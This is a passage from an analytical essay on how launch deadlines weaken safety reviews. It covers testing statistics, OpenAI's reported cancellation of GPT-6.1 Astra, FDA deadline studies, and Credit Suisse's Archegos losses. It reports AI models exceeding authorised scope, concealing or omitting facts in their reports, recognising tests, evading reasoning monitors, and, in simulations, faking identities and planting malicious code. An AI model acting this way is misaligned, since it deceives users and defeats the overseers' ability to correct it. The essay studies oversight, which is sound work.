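Take a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials, where a trial is one task given to the model, and a team that can run 2,000 trials a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n trials is

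1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to four test windows, including one of nine days, but does not reconstruct the GPT-4o tests. The last column gives the highest plausible rate of the behaviour, at 95 percent confidence, if the team saw no instances of it.

| Test window | Trials | Chance of seeing it at least once | Chance of seeing it at least twice | Highest plausible rate if the team sees nothing |
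|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 30,000 | 95% | 80% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9 days | 18,000 | 83% | 54% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 75% | 41% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 7 days, half the compute | 7,000 | 50% | 16% | 1 in 2,300 |

Shortening the window from 15 days to seven raises the chance of missing the behaviour from 5 percent to 25 percent. Halving the compute as well raises it to 50 percent. The cuts do more harm if the team needs to see the behaviour twice before anyone takes it seriously, since one strange result could be a glitch in the test. Together, they reduce the chance of two sightings from 80 percent to 16 percent.

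If customers run the model a million times a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs will occur about 100 times a day. That would be a nuisance if the behaviour were giving rude answers, but an emergency if it were trying to break into other computers.

A clean result from a short test can also lead to different decisions depending on whether the company has announced the launch. Suppose the team initially sees a 20 percent chance that the model has the fault. After seven days of testing at half the compute with no sightings, the chance is still 11 percent. If a delay would do the company little harm, the team should keep testing, because delay is then worthwhile at 10 percent. If the company has already announced the launch, a delay would do much more harm and is justified only at 50 percent, so the same result supports going ahead.

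Fixing the fault takes longer than finding it. The behaviour first appears after five days on average. The engineers then have to find the cause and retrain the model, and the team needs another 30,000 trials without seeing the behaviour to be reasonably sure the fix worked. At 2,000 trials a day, that takes 15 more days. With a one-week window, the company therefore has to delay the launch, launch with the fault, or launch with a fix that nobody has properly tested.

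More chips can make up for some of the lost time. A team that runs 4,000 trials a day needs seven and a half days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour, compared with 15 days at 2,000 trials a day. OpenAI can test on a larger scale than the table shows. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. If each task were an independent trial, 54,000 of them would reveal a one-in-10,000 behaviour with a probability of more than 99 percent. In the simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

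But people still have to read the flagged cases and decide which ones matter, and extra chips help less with that. Some tests are also inherently slow, such as a task that takes the model several days or an expert's attempt to build an attack with its help.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use. If it recognises half of the trials as tests and behaves well in those, 14,000 trials are worth 7,000, the same loss as halving the compute. If it recognises all of them, more time will not help. More trials also will not reveal a fault that depends on a kind of request the testers never thought of.

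### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks on some work and longer on certain larger runs, according to its September 1 account. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI had also strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds", so its standard for misaligned behaviour was probably stricter by the time its staff tested GPT-6.1.

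OpenAI then launched models quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. That schedule fits Mark Chen's July memo, which mentioned much shorter release cycles. A model that its maker expects to replace within two months resembles the short-lived products in Aghion and Tirole's example, which get no review unless someone also counts the harm to outsiders.

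On Monday, September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release, which was between three days and about five weeks away. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, was on September 29.

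The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. According to Ray, Jain said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The two faults are more dangerous together, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model conceals.

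The standard is fairly demanding, because a model can fail it without proof that it would cause a catastrophe and without having harmed a customer. "Didn't quite" suggests that the model missed it narrowly. Managers with a launch to protect can explain away a narrow miss most easily, so the decision is more impressive, although outsiders would need the scores and the pass mark to judge how close it was.

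However, faults that show up in a comparison with an older model are relatively easy to find. If the old model oversteps its instructions in 5 percent of tasks and the new one in 10 percent, a team that gives each model 1,000 tasks has about a 99 percent chance of finding a statistically clear difference. At 2,000 trials a day, the test takes one day. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a common fault that its tests measure well. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials, which testers could miss in a short window.

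The value of a safety comparison also depends on how safe the older model was. In its September 1 account, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. The company had built tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests that imitated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. Yet on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In the institute's simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects.

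Jackson (2026), describing the institute's report in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, added that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it described as real. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different. But the institute's findings came weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect the launch. They also suggest that a model can do better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and still have serious faults.

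### What happened to the model

When OpenAI cancelled the release, it vetoed one product but continued the line of development. According to Jackson, the company said it would use the same base model (the underlying network before the later stages of training) for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings that had stopped the release.

The next Astra version was GPT-6.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for customers' hardest projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, is dated November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it had planned to launch GPT-6.1. That is a substantial delay for a company that had released three models in September, but a much smaller loss than "scrapped" suggests.

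GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

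OpenAI released a model that was weaker than GPT-6 Astra in at least part of honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. There may be a good reason for this, since the evaluations may be different, the decline may be small, and leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. OpenAI also disclosed the result. Mowshowitz was less reassured, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be less safe.

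In one respect, GPT-6.2 was a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to stop than GPT-6.1, because the company had already lost one launch that autumn and losing a second would have hurt it more. Outsiders do not know whether anyone on the safety staff wanted to hold GPT-6.2 back or whether they all considered the remaining faults acceptable.

### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after the cancellation, David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

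Robinson's argument was mainly about pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as writing that his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he believes is necessary. On Robinson's account, capable people can follow the process at every launch and still do the work less carefully than it requires, because the next launch is always close. This is a different complaint from managers overruling safety staff.

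Robinson also objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He called this trial and error that "guarantees periodic failures", and warned that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

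There is a strong case for OpenAI's approach when faults are small and reversible, because releasing a model and watching it closely is probably the quickest way to improve it. A test team takes five days on average to find the fault in the earlier example, but a million uses a day would produce a case about every 14 minutes. Customers also make requests that no tester would think of. The argument fails for a fault that could do great damage the first time it occurs, because the company would learn about it too late.

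Monitoring after release can cover part of that gap. OpenAI has classifiers (automatic filters) that check the reasoning and actions of Astra models and stop activity that looks unauthorised. They can catch a rare behaviour that a short test missed if they recognise it and act before it does damage. The finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is sometimes better at evading one kind of monitor makes monitoring a weaker substitute for testing before launch.

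OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this answer concerns better tools. Working more with outside testers would help only if they received the model early enough. In Constantin's summary of the reply, OpenAI does not promise them or its own staff more time before each launch.

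OpenAI's best answer to Robinson was the release it had just cancelled. He could reply that one cancellation does not slow the other launches, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the following month. Robinson led work on transparency, so he saw many launches from the inside, but in the passages Constantin quotes, he does not identify a test that was cut short to meet a particular launch date. A fair check of his claim would compare the time testers said they needed for each launch with the time they got.

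### What the cancellation reveals about authority

The cancellation shows that OpenAI's safety reviewers had at least some resources and influence. Jain's staff had enough compute and time to run at least two relevant evaluations before the launch date. The results reached people who could stop the launch, even though two managers probably stand between Jain and Altman. The company then moved a date that it had a commercial reason to keep.

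Who made the decision is less clear. Jain explained it in public, but explaining decisions is part of a safety head's job, whoever makes them. Jackson attributes it only to OpenAI. Jain might have insisted and the executives given in, or Altman, Chen or Glaese might have read the results and decided without any argument. The board's Safety and Security Committee could also have intervened, although none of the accounts above suggests that it did.

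If the executives wanted to stop anyway, the case shows their judgment but doesn't show whether the reviewers could have forced them to stop. A safety veto is tested only when the two sides disagree. A safety head who has never had to overrule anyone may be powerful, or may work for people who happen to share the same concerns. Those people can leave, or their concerns can change when a competitor releases a better model.

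One cancellation is weak evidence that a lab's safety head has real authority. A rough calculation can compare two kinds of lab. In the first, the safety head has that authority and would stop a model like GPT-6.1 nine times in ten. In the second, executives make every decision, but they dislike bad test results and would stop it six times in ten. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first kind from 50 percent to 60 percent after a cancellation. If emails showed that the executives had wanted to launch, the chance of them stopping the model might be one in ten instead of six in ten, and the same cancellation would raise the probability of the first kind to 90 percent.

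OpenAI's executives had their own reasons to cancel the release. After the Hugging Face incident, releasing a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor would have been hard to defend if anything went wrong. They also already had three new models to sell and could expect another soon. On the other hand, Jackson pointed out that users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that cancelling a model on the eve of DevDay would be awkward. Jackson expected some people to suspect a publicity stunt, but investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so cancelling the model would have been a poor way to please them.

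Three kinds of record would help to identify who has authority: the safety staff's dated written recommendation, any objection from the research or product executives, and a list of earlier cases in which the staff asked for more time and did not get it. The list is probably the most useful, because refused requests for a few more days of testing rarely become public. OpenAI could publish it after each launch without revealing anything technical about its models.

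Jackson concludes instead that governments, rather than OpenAI, should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and even if OpenAI behaves sensibly, labs trailing it may ignore safety concerns to catch up. Government review would take the final decision away from people who profit from the release, but it would not remove time pressure, since reviewers also work to deadlines, as they do when approving new drugs.

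## Drug approvals made just before a deadline at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger veto than any safety team at an AI lab. A company cannot sell a new drug widely in the United States without the agency's approval, so an unfinished review keeps the drug off the market. But since 1992 the FDA has worked to target dates, and part of its budget depends on meeting them. Researchers can therefore use its records to test whether deadlines can weaken a review even when the reviewer keeps the full right to refuse. Several researchers found more safety problems in drugs that the agency approved just before a deadline. FDA officials disputed the data and found no reliable difference in their own analysis.

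### The bargain of 1992

In the two decades before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA faced no time limits on its reviews of drug applications. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on nine in ten applications by a target date. The target was initially 12 months after submission for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs, which treat illnesses with no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing drugs. After Congress renewed the act in 1997, the standard target fell to ten months.

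No law requires the FDA to meet its target dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The pressure to meet them comes mainly from money. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that an agency that missed its targets risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. They add that a late decision is obvious at once, while the damage from a careless one is uncertain and may take years to appear.

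Reviewers can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application, which often just returns the work to the company. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, suggest several reasons why haste might still favour approval. Politicians and the press judge the agency by how many drugs it approves, and nobody sees the harm that a rejected drug would have done. Companies, and sometimes patients, protest against a rejection immediately. About 60 percent of applications succeed anyway, so reviewers may start out expecting to approve. If that is right, reviewers habitually lean towards approval even though the legal default is to keep a drug off the market.

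### Approvals pile up at the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active molecules that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug still awaiting approval. The table gives their estimates relative to the baseline in their model, so only the pattern across each row matters.

| Type of drug | Deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
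|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 1993 to 1997 | 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, since 1997 | 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When the deadline for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak in approvals moved with it. The drop after the ten-month deadline is not statistically significant, but the other two drops are. A peak that moves with the deadline is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline. The FDA's critics and defenders agree that many approvals come close to the target date, but disagree about whether those approvals are worse.

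### Safety problems after approval

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that the drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems once patients were using them. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, these drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which caused liver damage. These examples are weak evidence on their own, because many safe drugs were also approved just before the deadline.

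The 2012 study covered a longer period. Its main safety analysis used 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It counted a drug as a deadline approval if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same illness. The table below includes boxed warnings, which are prominent safety warnings on a drug's label. The intervals are based on the researchers' published standard errors.

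| Problem after approval | Deadline approvals compared with others | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The estimate for withdrawals is the most alarming and the least precise. If companies or the FDA withdraw 2 percent of other drugs, it implies that they withdraw about 12 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline, but the interval runs from 3 to 39 percent. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance, and a company may drop a dosage form because it sells badly.

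Rushing could make a drug more dangerous even if the FDA was right to approve it. Near the end of the process, reviewers settle the drug's label, which includes warnings and says which patients should not take it. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time and had to rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often on drugs with deadlines than on drugs without them. Among drugs with deadlines, they found weaker evidence that those approved just before the target date got fewer consultations than the rest.

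A count of approvals and refusals would also leave out errors where a reviewer rightly approves a drug but with the wrong dose or without a needed warning.

### The FDA's reply

Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, responded to the 2008 study by saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," and added that the agency could always refuse. She was right about the agency's authority, which the researchers had not disputed. They were asking whether reviewers used that authority less carefully when time was short.

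The FDA's objections to the data were more serious. The agency could not reproduce the numbers, and deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said the differences between the two datasets were not small, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Throckmorton also said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group would be small and unusual. The Harvard researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by their findings, but FDA officials continued the argument in the journal's letters pages.

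In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 study too, writing that it left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could produce the same pattern) and contained several clear errors. With corrected data and more controls, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

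A further study by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, used the FDA's internal database to follow 219 drugs until July 2016. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of the review predicted a later boxed warning or withdrawal. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning. This difference may reflect the patients more than the six-month review deadline, since doctors accept more risk in treating a serious illness, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted in its report on the study.

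This null result means little for withdrawals, because there were only 11. If half of the 219 drugs were deadline approvals, and nine of the 11 withdrawals had come from that half, the difference would still have fallen just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The test was more sensitive for boxed warnings, because there were 30. If the odds of a warning were 3.3 times as high for deadline approvals, a study of this size would have detected the difference roughly three times in four. The result on warnings is therefore fair evidence against an effect as large as the 2012 estimate, though the study could have missed a smaller one.

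Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, had already compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 act and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. That doesn't contradict the Carpenter studies, which compared drugs approved at different times relative to the review deadline. Suppose 12 in 100 drugs received a boxed warning before the act. Afterwards, the extra reviewers might have cut the number from six to three among 50 unhurried approvals, while haste raised it from six to nine among the other 50, leaving the total at 12.

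Clark Nardinelli, one of the FDA officials in the dispute, worked on all three of these studies. Officials at the agency know its records better than any outsider and may well be right about the errors, but they were also defending their employer. A later study by Downing and colleagues, who were not part of Carpenter's group, also found evidence of an effect. The study, which the BMJ summarised, classed 52 new drugs, or 23.6 percent of its sample, as approved within 60 days of the deadline. After adjustment for other characteristics, those drugs had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the other drugs, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.1. The 23.6 percent share is far below Throckmorton's "vast majority", perhaps because many drugs go through several rounds of review, each with its own target date, and the two counts treated those rounds differently.

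### Harder drugs and slower reviews

Even with perfect data, the deadline might not be the cause of the safety problems. Reviewers may finish an easy application in seven months and need the full ten for a difficult one. If drugs that are harder to review are also more dangerous, deadline approvals will have more safety problems than early approvals even if nobody rushed.

Long reviews seem to go with riskier drugs. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) examined 260 drugs approved after October 2013. Drugs reviewed for more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about a sixth of the time other drugs took. The extra review time did not make those drugs safer than the rest, presumably because the FDA spent longest on the ones that worried it.

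The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues compared deadline approvals with all other approvals, including quick, easy reviews and those that ran past the deadline. Including the easy drugs would make deadline approvals look worse, while including the late ones would make them look better, so it is unclear which way the results are distorted.

To address this problem, the researchers also matched deadline approvals with similar drugs approved at other times, but matching accounts only for characteristics that appear in the data. They then compared deadline approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the act. If drugs that take 11 or 12 months are always riskier, the older drugs should have had the same problems. This comparison supported their main finding, although regulators had also become better at detecting safety problems in the meantime. A randomised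 trial that gave some applications two extra months would be far more convincing.

### Approvals before Christmas and Thanksgiving

Cohen, Gurun and Li studied approvals around calendar dates, which is closer to a random test because a drug's own review deadline can fall in any month. Reviewers had no formal quota to fill by the end of December, yet December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals from 1980 to 2016, about twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers think reviewers were finishing pending work before these dates.

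Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the United States, but not in Europe, where few people celebrate it. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would be approved just before an American holiday, so the difficulty of the drugs explains this pattern much less well than it explains the pattern at formal deadlines.

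The researchers checked other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in chemistry or biological target than others. Drugs whose formal target date fell in December had no more reports than others, which suggests that companies were not timing their riskiest applications to reach the FDA when it was busiest. Reports are a rough measure, because doctors and patients leave out many cases and widely used drugs receive more reports, but the difference remained after adjusting for the size of the American market.

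Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. That estimate is much less certain than the pattern behind it, since it assumes that more careful reviews would have prevented the extra reported deaths. But the calendar evidence makes it more likely that haste does some harm, though probably less than the largest odds in the 2012 study suggest. It also implies that reviewers can rush to meet a date even when they lose nothing by missing it.

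### What the faster reviews bought

The fees paid for many more staff. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the act. KFF Health News reported that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. A drug approved 14 months sooner can reach patients with fatal illnesses who would otherwise have died waiting for it.

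A longer deadline could lead to deaths by delaying useful drugs. As a rough calculation, suppose each of 100 new drugs would prevent 600 deaths a year. Holding them all back for two more months would result in 10,000 deaths that they could have prevented. If the extra time reduced the number of harmful drugs approved from 12 to two, the delay would save lives overall only if those ten drugs would otherwise have killed more than 1,000 people each on average. If the new drugs were only slightly better than existing ones and each prevented 60 deaths a year, that threshold would fall to 100.

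Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. In 2008, Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better, though he and his coauthors were not arguing for abandoning the deadlines. Some people who had wanted faster approvals were more critical. The 2012 paper quotes one AIDS activist who lamented that campaigners and regulators had together released toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked.

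### From the FDA to a company's own reviewers

Safety reviewers inside an AI company have less protection than FDA reviewers. A drug company cannot shorten the FDA's review time or set a reviewer's salary, although its fees help to pay the agency's staff. Line managers at an AI lab can often do both. If the FDA misses its deadline, the drug stays off the market, but a lab that launches by default will release its model even if the safety review is unfinished. If a target date makes the FDA's reviews worse, a launch date probably does at least as much harm to an internal review.

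The size of the deadline effect at the FDA does not carry over to AI labs, because their reviewers do different work. Human trials typically last five to ten years before a company applies for approval, and an application can exceed 100,000 pages. A hurried FDA reviewer reads this existing evidence less carefully, whereas a lab's reviewers must produce much of their evidence during the review window. A window as short as the nine days reported for GPT-4o can leave them with little evidence to assess.

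The 1992 deal also gave the FDA more reviewers in return for faster decisions. A lab that shortens its release cycle without hiring reviewers or reserving compute for them lacks the added review capacity that made the FDA's deadlines workable.

A lab could not easily test itself for a deadline effect. Researchers still disagree about the effect at the FDA after studying 337 drugs, and a lab that launches six major models a year would need 56 years to collect as many cases. It could more easily adapt a remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose for drugs, a "holding tank" for approvals rushed through before the end of a month or year. The regulator would review those drugs again, perhaps in early January, before allowing their sale. A lab could likewise require someone with no stake in the launch date to review any approval signed in the last few days before an announced launch. This would be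 similar to the minimum waiting periods that some people have proposed for AI models. The second reviewer would need the power to move the launch, or the extra review would be subject to the same deadline.

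## Risk officers in banks before large losses

In March 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, the investment firm Archegos, could not pay what it owed. The bank's risk staff had the right to refuse trades that took Archegos over its limits, and had known for almost a year that it was over them. Unlike FDA reviewers, who work for a government agency, and like safety reviewers at an AI lab, these risk officers worked for the company that stood to profit from what they reviewed.

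### How a trading limit works as a veto

A bank's chief risk officer leads the staff who estimate how much the bank could lose and try to keep that amount within agreed limits. The job usually covers regulatory, operational and competitive risks as well as financial ones, according to Fortune (2023). Banks call the traders and their managers the first line of defence because they are supposed to avoid reckless deals. Risk management is the second line, which checks the first.

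Risk officers can't examine every trade, so they set a limit for each client in advance. At Credit Suisse, any trade that would take a client over its main limit needed approval from Credit Risk Management, a department independent of the traders. On paper, this was a veto with a hold default, since the trade was not supposed to happen until the risk staff agreed.

However, the default covers only new trades. If price changes push a client over a limit, the bank stays exposed until somebody makes the client sell or put up more money. In October 2020, the bank's internal auditors counted 824 open breaches caused by market movements, which had lasted 100 days on average, and 180 caused by new activity, which had lasted 47 days on average. They attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines for ending breaches. A risk officer may have to win the same argument every week, while a safety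 reviewer has to win it only once to block the release of an AI model.

These figures come from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors. It draws on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records.

Credit Suisse had two main limits for Archegos. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, excluding the worst 5 percent of cases. The second was a $250 million limit on the loss the bank would suffer in a hypothetical market crash, after subtracting the client's deposit. The standard crash test assumed that share prices fell by 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in emerging markets and Japan.

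### How Archegos outgrew its limits

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager whose fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It did much of its trading through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on a share it did not own. When Credit Suisse entered a swap with Archegos, the bank typically bought the share or made an offsetting deal so that it would not lose money if the price moved. If the price fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear the loss. The bank's protection was the margin, a deposit Archegos made at the start.

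In 2019, Archegos asked for lower margins, saying that another bank offered better terms. Credit Suisse cut the standard rate on its swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. At the time, Archegos's bets on falling prices roughly offset its bets on rising ones, so the request looked fairly safe. Credit Suisse also obtained the right to demand more margin if a position grew too large to sell quickly. Positions regularly passed that threshold, but the business side never used the right.

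The margin was also static, so its dollar amount did not change as the shares rose. A deposit of $7.5 million on a $100 million position covers a fall of 7.5 percent. If the shares double, the same deposit covers a fall of only 3.75 percent. Dynamic margining instead recalculates the deposit as the client's holdings change.

During 2020, Archegos switched to betting heavily on rising prices. By September 1, it held $9.5 billion of positions at Credit Suisse, more than three-quarters of them bets on a rise, and the average margin on its swaps had fallen to 5.9 percent. The table shows how far over its limits it was by then.

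| Date in 2020 | Measure | Limit | Exposure | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $203 million | 10 |
| July 15 | Crash test | $250 million | $604 million | 2.4 |
| July 22 | Crash test | $250 million | $828 million | 3.3 |
| August 24 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $528 million | 26 |
| September 1 | Milder crash test | $250 million | Just under $500 million | Almost 2 |

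The risk staff had some reason to doubt the first measure. In January 2020, the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and some of the alarming numbers turned out to be errors. Checking each one took so long that staff began to discount them all. But they trusted the crash test more, and Archegos also exceeded the limit on that test in virtually every week from mid-July until it collapsed.

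### Changing the measure instead of the risk

The apparent improvement in the last row of the table mostly reflects a change in the test. At the end of August, the team that managed risk inside the trading business asked to judge Archegos by a "Bad Week" instead of a severe crash, which meant assuming falls of 20 and 30 percent instead of 30 and 45. Credit Risk Management agreed after the team argued that Archegos held shares in large companies, which are easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day.

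A milder test lowers the measured exposure by a larger percentage than it lowers the assumed fall in prices, because the bank subtracts the same deposit in both cases. Suppose a client has bet $10 billion on rising shares in developed markets and deposited $1 billion. A 30 percent fall costs $3 billion, so the exposure is $2 billion. A 20 percent fall costs $2 billion, so the exposure is $1 billion. Reducing the assumed fall by a third halves the measured exposure, even though the client's position has not changed.

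Credit Suisse also encouraged Archegos to add bets against the whole stock market. The crash test assumed that all shares in a market fell together, so in the test these bets offset the others. But they offered little protection against a fall in the few companies that Archegos had bet on. They also brought the bank more business from a client that was already too large.

In the autumn, Archegos's trades pushed one of the bank's British subsidiaries over its own limit. Credit Risk Management joined the business side in asking for a temporary increase, and the senior risk officer in the UK approved it without comment. In December, the bank moved the swaps to another subsidiary with a higher limit, and Archegos immediately exceeded that limit too. The same person was chief risk officer for both subsidiaries and the investment bank, which could otherwise have provided separate checks.

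Early in 2021, Credit Risk Management lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised both of its limits in the same review. The limit on potential exposure went from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with the new rating. The crash limit doubled to $500 million. The risk staff proposed the increases themselves, so nobody had to overrule them, and the investment bank's chief risk officer approved the exception.

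### The warnings

Some risk staff argued for stricter treatment of Archegos. In August 2020, Credit Risk Management told the business side that Archegos could not add to its bets on rising prices at the existing margins. Within about two weeks, the traders renewed six swaps that bet on rising prices, worth $78 million, for two years at a 7.5 percent margin. The investigators found no evidence that Credit Risk Management had approved the renewals. This is the closest the case comes to managers simply ignoring a veto, and the sum was small compared with what followed.

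On September 3, the credit analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that the risk team inside the business was no longer reliable. "All of the people that I would trust to have a backbone" were gone, he wrote, and a salesperson was running the team. The supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough. When the two pressed the team again, it said it was making progress.

Their best chance came at a new committee, which Credit Suisse set up after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, in March 2020. The loss was 31 times the $6.9 million in revenue that Malachite had brought in over the whole relationship. The committee's job was to find other clients who carried too much risk for what they paid. It discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September 2020, set no deadline for ending the breaches, and did not return to the subject for more than five months.

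By the second discussion, on March 8, 2021, Archegos had about $20 billion of swap positions with the bank, and the next-largest client had $5 billion. The committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining within a couple of weeks or, failing that, to ask for another $250 million. Nobody who attended could later remember where the $250 million figure came from. The bank's own proposal for dynamic margining, which it had sent to Archegos two weeks earlier, would have required about $1.3 billion at once.

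This committee's rules let it refer a case to the head of the investment bank only if its members could not agree. Since the risk officers did not press their objections, the committee had no disagreement to refer. Such a rule helps least when a control function has already started to defer. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of March 24, two days before the default.

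### Why the risk staff gave way

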